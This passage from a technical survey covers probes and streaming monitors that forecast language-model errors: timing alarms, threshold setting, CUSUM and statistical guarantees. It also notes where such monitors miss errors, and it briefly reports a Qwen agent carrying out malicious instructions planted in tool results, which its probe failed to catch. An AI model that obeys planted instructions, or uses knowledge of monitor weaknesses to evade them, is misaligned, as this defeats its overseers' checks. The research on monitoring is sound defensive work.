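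Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and all four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 cases. In the 12 cases where the original solution had ended wrong, 47.9% of the new continuations ended right, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. This model therefore occasionally abandons a right answer late, and the commitment principle holds as a tendency.

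Changes from wrong to right matter more for an error monitor. Among solutions still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of the forced answers rose by 8.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. Many answers that were wrong at that stage later became right, so a monitor that stopped those solutions would have lost correct answers.

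Zhou and colleagues distinguish the probability π_t that the model would be right if it answered at step t from the probability Φ_t that its final answer will be right if it continues. An error monitor that withholds answers needs Φ_t. An early-stopping method needs both, because stopping improves accuracy only when π_t is larger than Φ_t. For example, if two solutions each have a 50% chance of ending right, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, stopping now raises the first solution's chance of being right and lowers the second's.

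An ideal forecast of the final result also has no predictable drift:

E[Φ_{t+1} | everything written up to t] = Φ_t.

Suppose the forecast for each answer is 50% now and will be either 80% or 20% after the next step, with equal chances. The average forecast will still be 50%, but waiting a step separates the answers into two groups. A monitor that raises an alarm below 30% would let all of these answers continue now and stop half of them one step later.

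In one experiment, at 90 points where the model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming to have found a mistake and giving a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time, but when it continued, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A monitor that judged only the current answer would have flagged about two-thirds of these solutions, nearly all of them wrongly.

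### Forecasts that recognize hard questions

A probe can predict errors from the difficulty of the question, without any sign that the answer in progress is going wrong, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. This explanation is most plausible for very early forecasts.

The earliest possible forecast uses only the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on that state predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, the probe reached 0.842.

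Length is only a rough measure of difficulty. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test how well the tiers alone would predict success. A prompt-only score is the same for every attempt at a task and doesn't change as the model writes the code, so it can't be used to tell a failing attempt from a successful one. It could still help decide which tasks to send to a stronger model.

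David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, started slightly later, after the first four tokens of reasoning. The test used Qwen3-8B on 1,500 math problems, half easy and half hard. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 on all the problems, but 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on the full set. Most of the probe's improvement over chance (0.5) could therefore come from the difference in difficulty between the halves, although the results within each half show that the probe picked up more than that difference.

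In the same study, the probe's AUROC fell as it read more tokens, even though later readings should have more evidence. David attributes the fall to a change in the sample. Solutions to easy problems finish early, and by 512 tokens only 566 of the 1,500 solutions were left, most of them on hard problems. Within each difficulty level, performance stayed roughly constant.

The probe may also be partly predicting length, because some of the "errors" in David's data may be solutions that reached the 512-token limit before getting to an answer.

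### A forecast from the first 48 tokens

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to rule out these explanations one at a time. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model, meaning that it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. In the main task, each synthetic logic question lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the hidden states.

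The first version of the test cut each answer just before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and had the probe predict whether that line would be right. On 680 questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for surface features such as length and token confidence. But when Kirin checked 1,557 answers with a readable final choice, 871 (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking an existing answer instead of forecasting one.

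The cut could also come too early, because the model sometimes wrote an empty answer line before reasoning. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the original limit of 224 new tokens created false errors. Only 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit, compared with 94.2% of the answers that could be read when the limit was 448.

Kirin then generated about 600 new logic questions and read only the first 48 tokens of each answer. A program removed answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. To avoid a flattering cutoff, Kirin chose the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, without looking at which answers were right. The held-out test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence was close to chance at 0.515. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.129 to 0.365.

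Question difficulty could still explain much of this. Proof depth and prompt length reached 0.686 on the same answers. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline now combined token confidence with six facts about each question, such as proof depth and number of rules. One of the six was the correct option, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

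Comparing answers within each question removes the effect of differences in difficulty. Kirin paired right and wrong answers to the same question and counted how often the probe rated the right one as more likely to be right. Guessing would score 0.50. The table shows the results for both kinds of comparison.

| Test | Baseline | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set, across questions | 0.515 (token confidence only) | 0.758 |
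| Logic, second set, across questions | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Logic, second set, within questions | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K, across questions | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| GSM8K, within questions | not reported | 0.53 |

Across questions in the second set, the probe did no better than the baseline. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for that gain just included zero. Within questions, the probe picked the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs drawn from 43 questions (interval 64% to 83%), so question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's performance.

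The probe may be detecting how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In most pairs, the wrong answer concluded first. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer concluded first and 52% otherwise. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it suggests this explanation more than it confirms it.

The visible text contained much of the same information. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model, to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens. Its AUROC on the first set was 0.770, close to the probe's 0.758. When comparing answers to the same question in the second set, it picked the right one in 72% of pairs, and even a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 75%. DeBERTa's results were less stable, though. When Kirin relabeled the first set using the first final answer in each text instead of the last,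 DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. Hidden states are still convenient for a monitor because the monitored model already computes them, but these results don't show that they contain information missing from the text.

It is also unclear whether the forecast works outside the logic task. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, only 85 of the 1,907 held-out answers were wrong. When the probe compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it picked the right one in 53% of pairs, with an interval of 45% to 61% that includes chance. With a related version of the model on the logic task, the figure was 57%, and that interval also includes chance. Both tests included few errors, so neither rules out a signal.

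### Timing alarms against the onset

Kirin's probe made one prediction at a fixed place. A streaming monitor can raise an alarm at any token, so its evaluation also has to record when the first alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for this called PREWARN. They studied repetition, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Because this differs from giving a wrong answer, their figures don't show how early a monitor can forecast factual or reasoning errors.

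PREWARN needs an onset, the token at which the failure begins. For repetition, this is the first token of the first loop, before anything has visibly repeated. The 256 tokens before the onset form the warning window. The procedure then sets the monitor's threshold on validation data:

τ* = min{τ : |{r ∈ H : α_r < ∞}| ≤ β|H|}.

H is the set of healthy validation responses, and α_r is the position of the first token in response r whose score reaches the threshold τ, or infinity if no token does. β is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With β at 5% and 1,000 healthy responses, τ* is the lowest threshold at which no more than 50 of them raise an alarm.

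The threshold then stays fixed on the test data, and the evaluation compares each first alarm with the onset. If a loop starts at token 900, an alarm at token 750 gives 150 tokens of warning, while an alarm at token 950 only detects a loop that has already started. As De Negri and colleagues point out, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* instead counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, so results from the two kinds of study aren't comparable.

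They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the main test set, between 3% and 9% of each model's responses ended in a loop. The table shows the results with β at 5%. The length rule raises an alarm only on the last token of a response that reaches the 4,096-token limit, so it never gives advance warning. The adapted probes use low-rank adapters like those of Obeso and colleagues, but apply them in a second pass that leaves the original model unchanged.

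| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Apertus-8B | Linear probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus-8B | Adapted probe | 0.9982 | 72% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
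| Mistral-7B | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral-7B | Adapted probe | 0.9952 | 39% | 44 tokens after |

AUROC gives almost no information here about early warning, because it uses the highest score in the whole response, which usually comes from deep inside the loop. Two linear probes on Apertus had AUROCs of 0.9981 and 0.9994, but one flagged 4% of the tokens in the warning window and the other 19%. The length rule has as high an AUROC as the probes because every looping response runs to the limit and few healthy ones do.

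Some alarms come before the onset by chance. With random alarms at the same false-alarm rate, the first alarm preceded the onset in 25% of cases on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The linear probes clearly beat these rates on Apertus and Llama and did somewhat better on Mistral. Scores based on token confidence gave no useful warning, because token confidence becomes unusually high only once the model is repeating itself.

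Even the good results have weaknesses. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began later than the point at which a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have partly measured how long the response had been running. Adapters more than doubled the share of the warning window that the probes flagged but barely changed how often the first alarm came early. This is because many of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. On prompts from two sources left out of training, the linear probes' first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of cases on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

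Medicine has had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of a hospital system for predicting sepsis. The system's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but it fell to 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on those made before the staff had begun to test for or treat an infection. The system seems to have relied partly on the doctors' suspicions.

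### The step where a solution fails

To apply the same kind of test to wrong answers, an evaluator needs to know where each error begins. That is straightforward for a false name or date but much harder for a long solution, since a model can make a mistake and later correct it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the failing step by what happens when the model continues. They took wrong solutions to hard math problems by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, sampled 4 to 16 continuations from points along each one, and recorded the share that ended right. This share estimates Φ_t, the chance of a right final answer. They then computed

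V*_t = max_{t′ ≥ t} Φ_{t′},

which is the best chance at step t or any later step of the solution. The failing step is the first one at which V* is 0.1 or less.

Suppose the shares at five successive points are 0.75, 0, 0.50, 0 and 0. V* is then 0.75, 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, so the solution fails at the fourth point. The zero at the second point doesn't count as the failure because the solution was recoverable at the third.

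This definition sorts wrong solutions into three kinds. In a capability gap, V* is already 0.1 or less before the model writes anything. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end. The remaining solutions fail at a step partway through. Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong solutions at both model sizes. For these, an early alarm could save tokens or prevent a false answer, but another attempt by the same model would rarely succeed.

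When a solution failed partway through, the failing step came late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the larger one. In principle, that leaves plenty of time for a warning. But the probes couldn't find the step reliably, even with the complete solution available. In ten runs on 2,289 held-out solutions from the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the failing step never beat a length rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through a solution. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

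The hidden states may still contain this information. An average of five probes beat the length rule under one of two training setups. The labels are also noisy, because they depend on a few continuations at every second step. The researchers consider this the main limit on the result.

Ordinary correctness probes can also miss many solutions that fail partway through. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on final answers alone, and it separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only text features reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. With the cutoff at 0.5, the probe on the larger model missed 47% of the near misses but 81% of the solutions that failed partway through. A probe trained differently ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the weakness depends at least partly on the probe's training.

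### Checklist for a claim of early warning

1. Define the onset before looking at the monitor's scores. For a false name, it can be the first token of the name. For a failed derivation, it needs a rule that allows for later recovery.
2. Make sure the text before the alarm doesn't already state the answer. Read a sample by hand, since a program will miss some phrasings.
3. Judge each answer by how it ends, not by what it says when the alarm comes. Give the model enough tokens to finish, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.
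4. Set the threshold on separate questions to a chosen false-alarm rate per answer. Keep it fixed on the test questions and report the false-alarm rate there too.
5. Report the share of all wrong answers with a first alarm before the onset, together with the median lead. Compare both with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate.
6. Compare the monitor with token confidence, the number of tokens written so far, question difficulty, and a trained classifier that reads the same text.
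7. Test whether the monitor can separate right and wrong answers to the same question.
8. State how many wrong answers each result rests on and give an interval. If the interval includes the chance level, treat the result as unresolved.

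## Setting the alarm threshold

The best alarm threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A developer can put a number on that difference, or can limit the share of right answers that the monitor may stop. Either way, the developer has to set the threshold using results for whole answers, because the false-alarm rate per token is a poor guide to the rate per answer.

### What a wrong answer costs

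Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. (This λ is unrelated to the one in adapter training.) If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

This is at least 0, the value of abstaining, when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the model should answer when p is at least 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The cutoff for p is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.9 when λ = 9. If a monitor's score estimates the risk of an error, 1 − p, the cutoff on that scale is 1/(1 + λ), or 0.25 for λ = 3.

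The table applies three penalties to the invented 100-question example from the first section.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Points, λ = 0.1 | Points, λ = 1 | Points, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60 | 40 | 56 | 20 | −60 |
| Threshold 0.70 | 54 | 16 | 52.4 | 38 | 6 |
| Threshold 0.40 | 36 | 6 | 35.4 | 30 | 18 |

Each setting is best for one of the penalties. Running no monitor is best when λ is below 0.25, and the threshold of 0.40 is best when λ is above 1.8. A quiz game and a medical assistant could reasonably use the same probe with different thresholds.

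The cutoff rule applies to a finished answer. During generation, the monitor can also let the model continue and decide later. In the earlier example, the forecast is 50% now and will be either 80% or 20% after the next step, with equal chances. With λ = 3, the cutoff is 75%, so stopping now earns 0 points. Waiting earns 0.2 points if the forecast rises to 80% and 0 if it falls to 20% and the program abstains, for an average of 0.1. Stopping at the first forecast below the cutoff therefore loses points unless further tokens are expensive or the reader can already see the text. A system that holds back its output can use a lenient threshold during generation and apply the 75% cutoff at the end.

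### Checking the probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 75% of the answers the monitor gives a 75% chance of being right should be right. AUROC doesn't test calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged.

To check calibration, researchers sort held-out answers into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share that was right. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin:

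ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |share right_b − average prediction_b|.

Suppose 60 answers have an average prediction of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. Another 40 have an average prediction of 0.5, and 20 of them (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

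*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* reports an ECE of 0.142 and a Brier score of 0.188 for its monitor before recalibration. An average gap of 14 points between predicted and actual accuracy is large enough to reverse decisions. If the monitor gave an answer an 80% chance of being right but such answers were right only 66% of the time, answering with λ = 3 would lose 0.36 points on average instead of gaining 0.2.

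Isotonic regression is a common way to correct miscalibrated scores. It fits a non-decreasing curve that maps raw scores to the observed share of right answers. But a monitor can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for choosing which answers to stop. For example, a monitor that gave every answer a score equal to the model's overall accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

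Calibration doesn't control the false-alarm rate either, as a small example in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows. In it, a calibrated score gives 99% of answers a 0.5% chance of being right and the other 1% a 50% chance. A developer who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every answer whose chance of being right is 1% or less. Out of 100,000 answers, this rule stops 99,000, including 495 that were right. The other 1,000 include 500 right answers, so the rule stops 495 of the 995 right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

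Because 99.5% of those answers are wrong, stopping them is still sensible unless errors do almost no harm. The cost rule uses the chance that a stopped answer was right, which is 0.5% in this example, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the monitor stops, which is 50%.

### From tokens to whole answers

As the first section showed, false alarms accumulate over a long answer. If each token in a right answer has an independent probability q of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

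1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1%, this gives 10% for 100 tokens, 39% for 500 and 86% for 2,000.

In real text, neighboring tokens have similar hidden states, so their scores aren't independent and flags tend to cluster. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without an assumption about dependence, the rate per answer can be anywhere between q and nq, where q is the rate per token and n is the number of tokens. For 500 tokens at 0.1%, that is between 0.1% and 50%. Suppose 1,000 correct answers of 500 tokens each contain 500 flagged tokens. If the flags are scattered at random, they hit about 39% of the answers, but if they come in runs of 25, the 20 runs hit at most 2%.

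To find out which case applies, the developer has to let the model finish a set of answers, keep the correct ones and count how many raise an alarm at any point, because more token-level data can't settle the question. If false flags are scattered, they have to be very rare. In the repetition study by De Negri and colleagues, random flags on about one token in 10,000 were enough to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses.

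False alarms also accumulate across attempts if the program lets the model try again. If each attempt has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent attempts that would all have been right have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Gao therefore recommends defining the unit for which an alarm has consequences, such as an attempt or a whole task, before choosing the threshold.

### The Youden point and the false-alarm budget

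A simple rule picks the threshold with the largest value of

J = recall − false-alarm rate.

In the 100-question example, J is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 at a threshold of 0.40, so the Youden point is 0.70.

The rule contains a hidden assumption about costs. If the model gets R questions right and W wrong without a monitor, the monitor changes the total score by

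λ × W × recall − R × (false-alarm rate).

The Youden point maximizes this only when λW = R, which requires a penalty λ of 1.5 for a model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers, and 9 for a model with 90 right and 10 wrong. If the penalty for the second model is only 1, the monitor from the 100-question example still has a J of 0.50 but loses 3 points overall, because it removes 9 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

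When people can't agree on λ, a false-alarm budget is easier to specify. The developer chooses β, the largest share of right answers that the monitor may stop, then picks the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. PREWARN sets its thresholds this way.

A tighter budget can remove most of the early warning. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop, among the loops that De Negri and colleagues' linear probes flagged.

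| Model | Budget 1% | Budget 5% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 43% | 66% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 59% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 26% | 38% |

Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced rates between 5.2% and 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources, so they carried over well. These figures are for detecting repetition, not wrong answers, but the same trade-off applies to both.

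A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch very little when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao tested probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent that read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the instructions. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried them out at least once.

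In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to predict refusals by Llama-3.2-3B, focusing the training on false-alarm rates up to 10%. This lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at a 10% false-alarm budget from 78% to 81%. Training for a 5% budget lowered recall at that budget, so this method doesn't reliably help. Developers should still at least compare probes by recall at the budget they plan to use.

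A budget can also prevent a monitor from raising any alerts if the monitor's score has too few distinct values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts the progress of tool-using agents into a limited number of risk states. At a 10% budget, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts. Successful attempts had reached the highest-risk state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the budget.

A third kind of target is precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used probes that read only the prompt, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data were correct, and made no prediction below it. The method worked for behaviors such as declining to answer, though accuracy fell to 84% in one test of output formatting. It failed to predict whether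 a multiple-choice answer would be wrong.

Requiring 90% precision from an error monitor can be much stricter than necessary. If letting a wrong answer through is three times as bad as stopping a correct one (λ = 3), stopping an answer is worthwhile whenever its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

### Alarms that need several tokens

Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm filters out isolated flags. If scores are independent and answers are 500 tokens long, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per answer can flag about 0.01% of tokens when one flag triggers the alarm, and about 1% when it takes two in a row. The developer can therefore lower the threshold, as De Negri and colleagues note. The advantage is smaller when scores are clustered, because false flags often occur next to each other.

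The rule also delays the alarm and can miss short errors. In the "Sydney" example from the first section, the last three scores were 0.21, 0.46 and 0.83. Requiring two consecutive flags at a threshold of 0.70 would not have stopped the answer at "Sydney", but a threshold of 0.40 would have. Probes trained like those of Obeso and colleagues suit this rule poorly, because their training loss requires only one high score within each false name or date.

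A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up moderate evidence without requiring every score to be high. The standard update is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0,

where x_t is the monitor's score and k is an allowance, set between the typical scores of right and wrong answers. The alarm comes when S_t reaches a threshold h. Scores below k pull the sum down, but it never falls below zero, so a long safe stretch can't offset a later problem. Here is a short run with k = 0.30 and h = 0.60.

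| Step | Score x_t | Sum S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 (alarm) |

No score reaches 0.70, so a single-token threshold at that level would not have raised an alarm. A lone score of 0.83 in an otherwise low-scoring answer would exceed that threshold but raise the sum to only 0.53. CUSUM is therefore better at detecting errors that develop over many tokens, such as a derivation that goes wrong, than a single false name.

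Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, built a monitor of this kind for a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which backs up and tries again after an alarm. It scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes. It then finds q_j, roughly the share of reference windows from a similar position in the text that scored at least as high. Comparing windows by position reduces the drift with length that makes a fixed threshold easier to cross in long answers. The update is

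S_j = max(0, S_{j−1}) + log e_j,

where e_j is large when q_j is small. By their formula, a typical window with q_j = 0.5 lowers the sum by about 0.58, while one in the top 1% raises it by about 1.69. The threshold on the MATH-500 problems was 11.43, so an alarm from a standing start takes seven top-1% windows in a row, or about 256 tokens.

The paper sets the alarm threshold using 62 healthy development solutions, 3 of which (4.8%) triggered an alarm. With so few solutions, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 1% to 13.5%. The paper describes the threshold as an empirical setting without a guarantee, because overlapping windows break the assumptions behind the usual proofs.

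### Guarantees from a calibration set

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on one set of answers may give more on the next by chance. Methods with statistical guarantees allow for this with a margin that depends on the size of the calibration set, a separate collection of answers marked right or wrong.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two ways of setting the margin for a monitor with a single fixed threshold. The first, conformal risk control, gives the CRC monitor its name. If k of n right calibration answers raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

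(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β.

The formula includes one imaginary answer that counts as a false alarm. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most β on average over possible calibration sets, so some sets can still produce a threshold whose rate is above β. The second method, UCB (upper confidence bound), keeps the rate at or below β for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, but it requires a stricter threshold.

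The table shows how many false alarms each method allows in the calibration set for a 5% budget. The last column uses δ = 5% and an exact binomial calculation, as Gao and Sadhuka and colleagues do. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different bound.

| Right answers in the set | No margin | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | No usable threshold |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
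| 2,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

The 95% guarantee requires at least log δ / log(1 − β) right answers, which is 59 for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, so the method returned an infinite threshold. The monitor's false-alarm rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration answers and the future ones come from the same distribution, and they can fail when the model or the questions change. Ten samples of one answer don't count as ten independent answers. The guarantees also apply to right answers as a whole, not to each subject separately. One text-based monitor in Gao's tests had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, though the Slack figure is based on only two false alarms.

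Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on competition math. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the steps of a solution, supplied the scores. Both monitors met their guaranteed false-alarm rates and, on average, flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

The share of wrong solutions the monitors caught depended on the score. On Mistral-7B, with a false-alarm budget of about 30%, they caught more than 90% using the step-judging model and about 50% using the lowest token probability in each step. The guarantee held for both scores because it covers only false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also show how to guarantee a limit on missed errors instead, but a weak score can then lead to a high false-alarm rate.

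### Testing the whole history of scores

A fixed threshold ignores everything before the current score. The e-valuator method of Sadhuka and colleagues uses the full sequence and asks how much more typical it is of wrong answers than of right ones:

M_t = p_wrong(s_1, …, s_t) / p_right(s_1, …, s_t).

If M_t is 6, the scores so far are six times as likely in an answer that ends wrong. These distributions are unknown, so the method trains a small classifier for each step to estimate g_t, the chance of a right final answer given the scores so far, and computes

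M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the model's overall accuracy. With π = 0.6 and g_t = 0.2, M_t is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

If the ratio were exact, the threshold would need no calibration. On answers that end right, M_t would behave like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/β units is at most β, so an alarm at M_t = 1/β would keep the false alarm rate within β however long the answer runs. With β = 5%, the alarm would come at M_t = 20, which corresponds to a g_t of about 7% for a model that is right 60% of the time and about 31% for one that is right 90% of the time.

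This argument doesn't hold when the ratios are estimated, so the main version of e-valuator uses calibration data to set its threshold. It records the highest M_t in each correct calibration answer and applies the same kind of guarantee as the 95% one described above. The guarantee assumes that these answers are independent and come from the same distribution as future correct answers. It holds even if the classifiers are poor, although the monitor then catches fewer errors.

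Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows their results at a budget of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 0.40 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold with a guarantee | 12% | 36% |
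| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The guaranteed threshold on raw scores stayed far below the budget and missed most errors, while e-valuator used more of the budget and caught more than twice as many errors as that threshold did. But a 40% budget gives up a large share of right answers, so tighter settings are more relevant to most users. On the MATH problems, one setting cut token use by 16% but also lowered overall accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one right answer in seven.

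Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage for e-valuator. In their math tests, e-valuator's data-based version caught about as many errors as the single UCB threshold but raised alarms later. The version with the theoretical threshold exceeded its budget on Mistral-7B at the 5% and 10% settings.

The delay comparison slightly favors monitors that miss late errors, because it counts only the errors each monitor caught. The two studies also used different models and scores, which may explain the disagreement. When each new score reflects the whole answer so far, the earlier scores may add little information. A developer can fit both methods to the same few hundred labeled answers and compare them at the chosen budget.

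### A guarantee about when to stop thinking

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies similar statistics to early stopping, ending a model's reasoning when further reasoning is unlikely to change the result. It uses the Learn then Test framework instead of conformal risk control. It starts with the most cautious threshold and tests whether the calibration data rule out too high a risk. It then tries less cautious thresholds until a test fails, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

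This limits the average risk with high probability over calibration sets, again assuming that future questions resemble the calibration questions. In the main version, a probe predicts whether the current answer matches the one the model would give after its full reasoning. The risk is the gap between that prediction and the truth.

In tests on three reasoning models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the method removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without lowering accuracy on 50 held-out questions similar to the calibration set. On three other benchmarks, tested with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it removed at most 20%. The probe for matching answers generally stayed within its error limits on those benchmarks.

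A second probe, which predicted whether the current answer was right, was overconfident on the held-out questions and the other benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions that the model never solves, however long it reasons. These questions are the most important ones for an error monitor to recognize, but the more reliable probe doesn't flag the model's answers to them as errors, because a wrong answer that the model never changes also matches its final answer.

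## Stopping and declining to answer

The simplest response to an alarm is to halt generation, discard the text and show "I don't know". On hard factual questions, this removed at least 80% of the wrong answers of five open models, but also 46% to 71% of their right answers. A program can instead keep the answer and lower its stated confidence. This keeps the right answers available, but it helps only if readers heed the warning.

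### Five models on SimpleQA

Obeso and colleagues tested halting on SimpleQA, using probes with adapters and a KL penalty. They stopped each answer at the first token whose score passed the threshold of 0.5 and returned an abstention.

Multiplying the reported attempt rate by the reported conditional accuracy gives the number of right answers. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1 of every 100 questions and got 27.9% of those right, which makes 21.2 right answers and 54.9 wrong ones. It declined the other 23.9. With the monitor, it attempted 19.1 questions and got 50.4% of those right, which makes 9.6 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones.

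The table gives the same conversion for all five models. The last column shows what would remain if a program halted answers at random until its attempt rate matched the monitor's.

| Model | No monitor | Monitor at 0.5 | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 right, 54.9 wrong | 9.6 right, 9.5 wrong | 5.3 right, 13.8 wrong |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 right, 24.0 wrong | 2.9 right, 4.7 wrong | 1.4 right, 6.2 wrong |
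| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 right, 54.4 wrong | 2.1 right, 7.1 wrong | 0.8 right, 8.4 wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 right, 8.1 wrong | 1.1 right, 1.1 wrong | 0.4 right, 1.8 wrong |
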